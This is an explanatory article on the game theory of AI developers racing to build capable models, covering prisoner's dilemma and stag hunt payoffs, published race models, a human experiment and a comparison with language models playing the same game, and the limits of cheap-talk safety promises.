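# Game theory of competing AI developers and what they say about safety

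## Two developers, their moves and their messages

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the other companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models compete to improve them quickly. Testing and safeguards take time, which a rival can use to get ahead, so each developer has to decide how fast to build. It also has to decide what to tell the public about safety, which need not match what it does. A developer can slow down without announcing it, or say it is being very cautious while still building at full speed.

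Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers have used it to model races between AI developers, and economists have a separate, older theory of communication between parties whose interests differ. Few published models combine the two. Together, they bear on whether public statements about safety, including those a developer can make without giving anything up, can stabilize the competition, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

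### Audiences and kinds of statement

What a developer says about safety usually reaches several audiences at once. Rivals may adjust their speed in response, customers decide whose product to buy, investors decide what the company is worth, staff can leave, and regulators can write rules or hold off. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* covered rival executives' reactions, as well as the questions of how investors would take the idea and whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace.

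Game theorists classify statements by what backs them, and call those with no backing cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A chief executive who says only that the company puts safety first is engaging in cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such talk is cheap only in the sense that it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. If a listener acts on it, the consequences can be large for both sides.

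A costly signal is an act or statement that burdens sincere and insincere senders differently, which lets observers tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea, and the textbook case is a worker who proves high ability by taking a course that a less able worker would find too burdensome. A developer might similarly try to show its sincerity by holding back a finished model for six months. This works as a signal only if the delay does more harm to a company bent on winning than to one that meant to go slowly anyway.

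Verifiable disclosure is a statement with evidence that the audience can check, such as the results of a safety test that an outside evaluator can rerun. The sender can withhold the evidence but cannot fake it. A commitment is a promise that someone can enforce, or that the sender would be worse off for breaking, such as a contract with a penalty clause or a condition attached to a licence. One announcement can combine several of these. Amodei's appeal to the industry bound nobody, but outsiders could later check whether the promise in the same essay to bring in third-party evaluators had been kept.

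### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and their payoffs. The players here are two developers, but customers or regulators can also be players when their choices affect the result.

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation where it might have to choose. If a developer chooses its speed only once, without communicating, its strategy is just one of two options. Careful means accepting delay for the sake of safety, and Fast means putting speed first.

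A payoff is a number that ranks the outcomes for one player. It can stand for profit or, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, anything else the player cares about, including winning or feeling guilty. When chance affects the outcome, the player's expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A strategy is dominant if it is a best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Let u_i(s) be player i's payoff when the players follow the set of strategies s, and let u_i(s; r) be its payoff when player i alone switches to r. Then s is an equilibrium if u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s; r) for every player i and every alternative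 r. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise among their strategies.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an announcement test: strategies are in equilibrium if all the players could announce them at the same moment and nobody would want to reconsider. They also read an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest as long as the others keep it. Without a court or regulator to enforce it, a pact between two developers to slow down therefore lasts only if keeping it is each developer's best response to the other keeping it.

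Nash assumed that the players act without communicating. To study statements, we have to add them to the game as moves. Suppose that each developer first announces either "careful" or "fast", hears the rival's announcement, and then chooses its speed. A plan now consists of an announcement, a speed if the rival says "careful", and a speed if the rival says "fast". Each developer therefore has eight possible plans instead of two, and some of them are deceitful, such as announcing "careful" and going Fast whatever the rival says.

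Developers also know things about themselves that outsiders do not, such as what they would lose by delaying, what they intend, and how their own safety tests came out. Game theorists call this private knowledge a player's type. John Harsanyi extended Nash equilibrium to games of this kind. When messages come before actions, economists commonly use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be best given their beliefs about the others' types, and those beliefs to be consistent with the strategies. For example, if careful and reckless developers would all announce that they are careful, the announcement cannot change a listener's beliefs.

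### A market worth 100

The following example is an illustration. Its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy, and nobody has measured them.

Two developers compete for a market worth 100. Each chooses once between Careful and Fast, without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same speed, they split the market evenly. If only one is Fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Being Fast also carries a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer can create by rushing and that all developers bear. Whether one or both are Fast, a disaster wipes out both companies with probability p and leaves them with nothing.

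If only one developer chooses Fast, it therefore has a 1 − p chance of receiving 80, so its expected payoff is 80(1 − p). The other payoffs follow the same way.

| What the two developers do | Payoff | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 50 each | 50 | 50 |
| One Fast: payoff to the Fast developer | 80(1 − p) | 64 | 40 |
| One Fast: payoff to the Careful developer | 20(1 − p) | 16 | 10 |
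| Both Fast | 50(1 − p) each | 40 | 25 |

Speed here shifts market share from one company to the other without enlarging the market, and it puts the whole 100 at risk. The developers' combined payoff therefore drops from 100 to 100(1 − p) if either goes Fast.

When p = 0.2, a developer that expects a Careful rival gets 50 by being Careful or 64 by being Fast. If it expects a Fast rival, it gets 16 by being Careful or 40 by being Fast. Fast has the higher payoff in both cases, so it is dominant, and the only equilibrium has both developers Fast with 40 each. Both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story that Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, made up about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

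Holt and Roth report that subjects in many prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate to some extent, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. The equilibrium does show that this cooperation is unstable, since each subject could gain by abandoning it. Holt and Roth also give an example from outside the laboratory that resembles a race between developers. American appellate judges each tried to hire law clerks slightly earlier than their competitors, until they were making offers to students two years before the job began, based on first-year grades. The judges then agreed to a moratorium on hiring until September 2003. Holt and Roth predicted that further changes would be necessary, because the moratorium alone left the judges' incentives largely unchanged.

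If p rises to 0.5, each developer's best response is to match its rival. Against a Careful rival, Careful yields 50 and Fast only 40, because the lone Fast developer has an even chance of losing its larger share. Against a Fast rival, Careful yields 10 and Fast 25. The game is now a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria in which neither developer randomises. In one, both are Careful and each gets 50, and in the other, both are Fast and each gets 25. Both developers prefer the first, but neither can bring it about alone.

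The boundary between the two games lies where a lone Fast developer does exactly as well as it would by staying Careful:

80(1 − p) = 50, so p = 1 − 50/80 = 0.375.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the hazard is below 0.375 and a stag hunt when it is above. This boundary depends on how much of the market a lone Fast developer captures. It would fall to about 0.17 if that developer took 60 instead of 80, and rise to 0.5 if it took everything. Restraint is harder when the prize for going first is larger and easier when the hazard is larger, at least for developers that believe in the hazard.

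In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found the same two games on either side of a similar boundary, with countries as the players and a fixed shared cost instead of the probability p. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise model capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

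Crossing the boundary does not change the best response to a Fast rival, which is Fast at every p below 1 because 50(1 − p) is always more than 20(1 − p). The rival has already created the hazard, so a developer that chooses Careful gives up market share without making anyone safer. This result assumes that a second Fast developer adds no danger, but it still holds if the second adds a little. If one Fast developer creates a disaster risk of 0.2, a second would have to raise the risk above 0.68 before Careful became the better response to Fast.

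It also matters that both developers agree about p, because one optimist is enough to set off the race. Suppose one puts the risk at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, and each knows the other's estimate. Fast is dominant for the first. The second would prefer to be Careful if its rival were Careful, but it can work out that its rival will be Fast, so it goes Fast too, for an expected payoff of 25 instead of 10.

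In this highly simplified example, two equally strong developers choose once, at the same time, between two speeds. Published race models relax some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can set any speed from a pause to the maximum at every date. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), companies race over many rounds, and an unsafe company risks setbacks to itself. The example's payoffs also leave out harm to the rest of the world unless a developer cares about it, so an outcome that suits both companies could still be bad for everyone else.

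### How sure a developer has to be

In the stag hunt each developer wants to do what its rival does, and it has to choose before it can see what that is. Its choice then depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to be Careful. Call that probability q. At p = 0.5 the expected payoffs are:

Careful: 50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q

Fast: 40q + 25(1 − q) = 25 + 15q

The two are equal when 25q = 15, or q = 0.6. Careful is the best response only if the developer thinks its rival at least 60 percent likely to be Careful. (At exactly 60 percent it is indifferent. For that reason the game has a third equilibrium, in which both developers randomise and each is Careful with probability 0.6. It pays 34 each, and a slight change in either developer's belief is enough to upset it.)

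The 60 percent threshold is hard to meet. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so considers Careful and Fast equally likely, expects a payoff of 30 from Careful and 32.5 from Fast. It therefore chooses Fast, even though both companies would be twice as well off in the Careful equilibrium as in the Fast one. The rival faces the same calculation, so each developer has to estimate how likely the other is to be Careful, which depends on how likely the other thinks the first is to be Careful.

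For other levels of hazard, the threshold is 30(1 − p)/(50p). It is 90 percent when p is 0.4, 40 percent when p is 0.6 and 15 percent when p is 0.8. It reaches 100 percent at the boundary of 0.375, and below that no degree of confidence in the rival is enough.

A change of belief can therefore change the developer's choice or have no effect on it. At p = 0.2, Fast beats Careful by 24 when the developer is certain that its rival is Fast, and by 14 when it is certain that its rival is Careful. A rival's promise, even one the developer believes completely, gives it no reason to slow down. To change its choice, a statement would have to do something else, perhaps persuade the developer that the hazard is larger than it had thought, or bind it to a penalty that cancels the gain from going Fast. At p = 0.5 the choice depends on belief, but a statement changes it only by moving q across the threshold.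 Raising q from 30 to 50 percent leaves the listener Fast, while raising it from 55 to 65 percent makes the listener Careful.

Economists have disagreed about how much unsupported talk can do here. Farrell and Rabin describe some who scoff at the idea that anyone would tell the truth when lying carries no direct penalty, and others who assume that players who can communicate will settle on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. They reject both views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that talking beforehand may let the hunters in a stag hunt reassure each other and make the better equilibrium more likely, but that it is not clear that it does so in general. For two developers that cannot see each other's plans, the questions are which statements can change a developer's belief that its rival will be Careful, and when that change affects what either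 developer does.

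## Payoffs and equilibria of the race when nobody speaks

The two-developer example assumed fixed values for the market share a lone Fast developer wins and the probability of a disaster. In the published models, both depend on factors such as how far ahead one developer is, how long the race lasts and how many companies take part. The players in these models cannot send messages, but the models are still relevant to messages because they show what a developer would have to learn about its rivals or the hazard to choose a different speed.

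### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n developers competing to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability x, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest x − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not reduce this risk.

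A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between the developers. At e = 0 they do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a developer's score, so when µ is large, doing so rarely lets a developer overtake a more capable rival.

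Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. Suppose first that nobody knows any capabilities, including their own. If a developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se. The cost is ε times the 1/n chance that it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is larger.

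If each developer knows only its own capability, strong developers take fewer risks than weak ones:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is larger.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e.

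The probability of disaster follows by averaging 1 − s over the possible winners. Writing k for en − e + 1, it is:

- with no information, 1 − µ/(en), or 0 once µ reaches en;
- with private information, 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) above;
- with public information, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e, to which (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) has to be added above.

Here are the results for some sample values.

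| Developers, enmity, maximum capability | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| n = 5, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race in this model is always safest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. When they know only their own, a reckless winner must have low capability, so it can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both of them are. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge, but the reverse is true in the last row, where there is little enmity and capability counts for little.

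Benchmark scores and product launches give rivals this kind of information. In the model, an accurate report that the runner-up has nearly caught up makes the leader cut back on safety, even though nobody's intentions have changed. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement would need. They meant their no-information case to resemble AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. It fits less well for companies that constantly compare their models with each other's.

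### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into W rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE, which correspond to Careful and Fast. In the paper's notation, an UNSAFE developer moves s times as fast as a SAFE one. Playing SAFE costs c. Each round brings a market benefit b, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize B.

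An UNSAFE developer runs two risks. In any round, it is found out with probability p_fo, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round. A developer that is UNSAFE throughout also has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it has gained. The payoffs from one round to the developer in the left-hand column are as follows.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
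|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 |

In Han and colleagues' standard case, c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5. Without detection, SAFE yields a payoff of 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while UNSAFE yields 2.4 and 2, so UNSAFE is better in every round whatever the rival does. If the detection probability p_fo is 0.5, SAFE yields 1 and 1.8 and UNSAFE yields 1.2 and 1.5, so each developer does best by playing the opposite of its rival. The payoff from being the only SAFE developer rises from 0.6 to 1.8 because that developer has the whole market to itself whenever its rival is caught.

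The prize can far outweigh the payoffs from each round. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, it is worth 100 per round, compared with a market benefit of 4. The next table gives the average payoff per round over the whole race for developers that stick to one move throughout, with p_fo still at 0.5.

| Setback risk p_r | Both SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
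| 0.2 | 51 | 1.8 | 121.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60.5 | 30.6 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 1.8 | 45.4 | 23.0 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.2, both developers are better off UNSAFE, so they face no dilemma. At 0.6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7 and 0.9, it is a stag hunt. To choose SAFE, a developer has to think its rival is about 79 percent likely to be SAFE at a risk of 0.7, but only 14 percent likely at 0.9.

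Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who, rather than working out a best response, tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. SAFE tends to prevail if it has the higher payoff against a rival equally likely to play either move. When the prize dominates, they find that everyone would be better off playing SAFE if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but that SAFE prevails only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). They call the range between these boundaries, 0.33 to 0.78 when s = 1.5, the dilemma zone.

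The same payoffs give another boundary, at 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, above which SAFE is the best response to a SAFE rival. This boundary splits the dilemma zone into a prisoner's dilemma up to 0.67 and a stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.78, where players are too unsure of each other to settle on SAFE.

Adding competitors widens the zone. With five developers, its upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one UNSAFE developer, which then wins. Han, Pereira and colleagues note in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) that reciprocity, in which a developer starts SAFE and then copies its rival, usually promotes cooperation in repeated games but makes no difference in a short race. By the time the developer reacts, it has fallen too far behind to catch up.

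The setback in this model affects only the UNSAFE developer, whereas the shared hazard affects everyone. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out the SAFE rival too, and the boundaries for a short race did not change. A SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one would have lost the prize anyway, so it loses little more in a disaster.

Detection also matters little in a short race, because a developer that is caught loses only that round's income and can still win the prize. In a very long race, the income from each round outweighs the prize, so the chance of being caught, p_fo, becomes one of the main influences on developers' behavior. Customers who abandon an unsafe developer therefore influence it less the nearer it thinks the prize is. Han and colleagues find that in very long races, developers can be too cautious for the general good when the risk is low.

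### More firms and a limited budget

AI developers also have to divide their limited chips, money and staff between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

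They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI first has a payoff of 100 for a firm if no catastrophe follows, a catastrophe has a payoff of −200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. The expected payoff of building AGI first is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival builds it first, the firm wins nothing and faces the same risk, so its expected payoff is −80. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, which has a payoff of 0, but if somebody is going to, it gains 60 by being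 first.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI more dangerous.

In this model, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. That could not happen in the two-speed example when Fast was dominant. Here firms can adjust their budgets gradually, so when one rival eases the pressure a little, the others respond with a little more safety. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that executives who warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep investing billions need not be acting out of public spirit, since common rules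 would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives developers to race. Each developer wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to complete this period, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1 percent.

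If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 75 percent, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the gap in catastrophe probability. Removing the contest before making developers bear the full hazard closes over 90 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the contest's share is 65 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, that average is 44 percent.

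These figures are tentative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The exercise shows how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast, but it doesn't establish that they do.

Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about unilateral restraint. When one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead.

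Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities raises the danger concerns a different kind of information, so it need not conflict with this one. In their model, the leader hurries when it learns that a rival is close behind, whereas here the rival learns how the leader did it, which removes the lead altogether. Real publications often arrive late and leave things out, so a competitor may learn from them where it stands without being able to catch up.

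### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who discuss AI races disagree about which game the developers are playing, and whether reassurance between rivals could ever work depends on which game it is. A slightly more general version of the two-speed game shows what they disagree about.

Let the prize be V, and let a lone Fast developer's share of it be w, which is more than half. Developers that choose the same speed still split the prize. A disaster, which still has probability p if either is Fast, now does each developer damage D on top of destroying the prize. A developer facing a Careful rival should be Careful if

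V/2 > (1 − p)wV − pD, or p > (w − ½)V/(wV + D).

A developer facing a Fast rival should be Fast if

(1 − p)V/2 − pD > (1 − p)(1 − w)V − pD.

The running example had V = 100, w = 0.8 and D = 0, which puts the boundary between the two games at p = 0.375. The boundary falls to 0.17 if D is 100, and to about 0.06 if D is 400. A developer that regards a disaster as much worse than bankruptcy is therefore in a stag hunt even when the risk is fairly low. A larger prize relative to the damage raises the boundary.

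In the second inequality, pD appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice when the rival is Fast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI, where the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing because the risk enters every player's payoff.

The best argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma is that the winner would take nearly everything while much of the harm would fall on other people. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses then has a large w and a modest D, and would go Fast even if it trusted its rivals completely. Gan's results give this view some support, since the contest for the prize drives much of the outcome in that model.

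A related argument is that somebody will race no matter what the others do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international treaty on safety "fanciful". However, Fast is the best response to a Fast rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so companies' racing is consistent with either game.

The argument for a stag hunt is that a developer that took the danger seriously would hold back if it were sure its rivals were doing the same, because the disaster would destroy the winner along with everyone else. With w = 0.8 and D equal to the prize, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the lower end of Gan's range, is enough to make Careful the best response to Careful. On this view, developers race because they do not trust each other, and better information about rivals' plans could change what they do.

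Some people reject both descriptions because they think the hazard is small and faster progress is valuable. They can be right in Han and colleagues' model, where both developers are better off playing UNSAFE when the risk is below 0.33, but not in the running example, where speed creates no value. Much of the dispute is therefore about p, w and D, which nobody has measured for real developers.

### People and language models in the race

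In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of Han and colleagues' race. Of the 471 participants they recruited online, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. They could not talk, but after every round they saw what the other had done and how far each had got.

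Choosing SAFE moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing UNSAFE moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round matched the standard case without detection. Two SAFE players got 1 each, and two UNSAFE players got 2 each. When their choices differed, the UNSAFE player got 2.4 and the SAFE player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The leader at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

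Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds however often they had chosen UNSAFE.

Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players who choose the same move throughout. Over an expected nine rounds, with p as the maximum risk, two SAFE players get 59 each and two UNSAFE players get 68(1 − p) each. If they differ, the UNSAFE player gets 121.6(1 − p) and the SAFE player 5.4. Three thresholds follow:

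- Above p = 0.132, two SAFE players do better than two UNSAFE ones.
- From p = 0.515, SAFE is a best response to SAFE, since 59 is then at least 121.6(1 − p).
- Above p = 0.921, UNSAFE is no longer a best response to UNSAFE, since 68(1 − p) is then less than 5.4.

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, racing suits both players. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt. It is very lopsided at 90 percent, where SAFE is the better choice even if a player thinks its rival is only 3 percent likely to choose SAFE. None of the three groups was in the prisoner's dilemma range, which runs from 13.2 to 51.5 percent.

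When players can react to each other, always playing SAFE is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play UNSAFE once, play SAFE from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. At 10 and 60 percent risk, the equilibria consist of UNSAFE play. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with SAFE and then copy each other, so neither ever plays UNSAFE.

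People did not behave like this. They chose UNSAFE 64.0 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 55.8 percent at 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between 60 and 90 percent, the comparison they had registered in advance. They added the 10 percent group later. Participants' taste for risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. The researchers' evolutionary model fit the data only when imitation was almost insensitive to payoffs.

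The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a participant would play UNSAFE more than doubled after the opponent played UNSAFE. The association was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weak. When both participants had just played SAFE, those further behind were more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but this was significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). After a participant's own UNSAFE move, the relation disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers looked for the effect after their registered hypotheses had failed, so it needs a new test.

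In *Humans Are More Diverse*, researchers gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. People chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time in those rounds. Results for each level of risk are published for five of the models, based on ten races per level.

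| Share of UNSAFE choices at a maximum risk of | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models played UNSAFE less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing UNSAFE almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of any one model did.

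The effect of falling behind also depended on the model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 19.7 percent of the time when leading and 33.1 percent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent in every position. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taker, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading (63.2 percent) than when last (50.2 percent), possibly because playing UNSAFE had put it in the lead. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's UNSAFE rate was 16.2 percent with three players, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five.

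These results are poor evidence about what a company would do. Changing the described attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

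## When a promise to be careful changes a rival's choice

The players in these models and experiments could not talk to each other. Suppose instead that the two developers in the running example can each announce "careful" or "fast" before choosing a speed. If both know all the payoffs, this cheap talk can matter only by changing what the rival expects.

### Rivals that do not listen

Whatever the payoffs, two developers can always end up in what economists call a babbling equilibrium, where each ignores the other's announcements. A developer whose rival ignores its announcements loses nothing by saying the same thing whatever it plans to do, and the rival is right to ignore announcements that are unrelated to the developer's plans. At p = 0.5, for example, both developers might announce "careful" and then go Fast regardless of what they hear. Neither can do better on its own, since being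 Careful would cut its payoff from 25 to 10 and a different announcement would have no effect.

The same game also has an equilibrium in which each developer's announcement affects its rival's choice. Each developer announces "careful", then chooses Careful if its rival has announced the same and Fast if not. Both therefore choose Careful and get 50. A developer that announced "careful" but chose Fast would get 40, and one that announced "fast" would set off a race and get 25.

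Heller and Kuzmics (2021) note in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* that communication by itself only adds equilibria, because every equilibrium of the game without talk remains as a babbling equilibrium, in which players ignore the messages. Talking therefore cannot guarantee that the developers will choose Careful.

Farrell and Rabin accept this but think babbling is an absurd prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener may disbelieve a promise but will not treat it as meaningless. Whether the listener believes it depends on whether a developer that intends to go Fast has a reason to promise otherwise.

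### Two tests of a promise

When p = 0.2, a developer that plans to go Fast gets 64 if its promise makes the rival Careful and 40 if it does not. Making the promise does not lower its payoff, so it promises. A developer that plans to be Careful has even more to gain, 50 instead of 16, so it promises too. Since both make the same promise, the rival learns nothing from it. Even if the rival believed the promise, it would still go Fast, because Fast is its dominant strategy. Farrell and Rabin work through a similar prisoner's dilemma and conclude that talk cannot get the players to cooperate.

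When p = 0.5, a promise to be careful is more likely to change the rival's choice, though economists disagree about how much more likely. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A developer whose rival believes its promise expects that rival to be Careful. The developer then gets 50 by keeping the promise and 40 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing.

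In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued for a stricter test, which a promise passes if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test "self-signalling". A developer that plans to go Fast gets 40 against a Careful rival and 25 against a Fast one, so it also wants the rival to believe its promise to be careful. The promise therefore fails the test, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to play the better equilibrium gives neither player any information about what the other will do.

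| Hazard and the speaker's plan | Payoff if the rival is Careful | Payoff if the rival is Fast | Gain from persuading the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, Careful | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| p = 0.2, Fast | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| p = 0.5, Careful | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| p = 0.5, Fast | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A larger hazard does not help a promise pass Aumann's test, because a Fast developer gains 80(1 − p) − 50(1 − p) = 30(1 − p) from having a Careful rival, which is positive at every p below 1. A more damaging disaster would not help either, because a Fast developer faces the same risk whatever its rival does. In the running example, a promise to be Careful is therefore self-committing when p is above 0.375 but never self-signalling. It could be self-signalling only if a Fast developer gained nothing from a slower rival, which is hard to imagine when both want the same customers.

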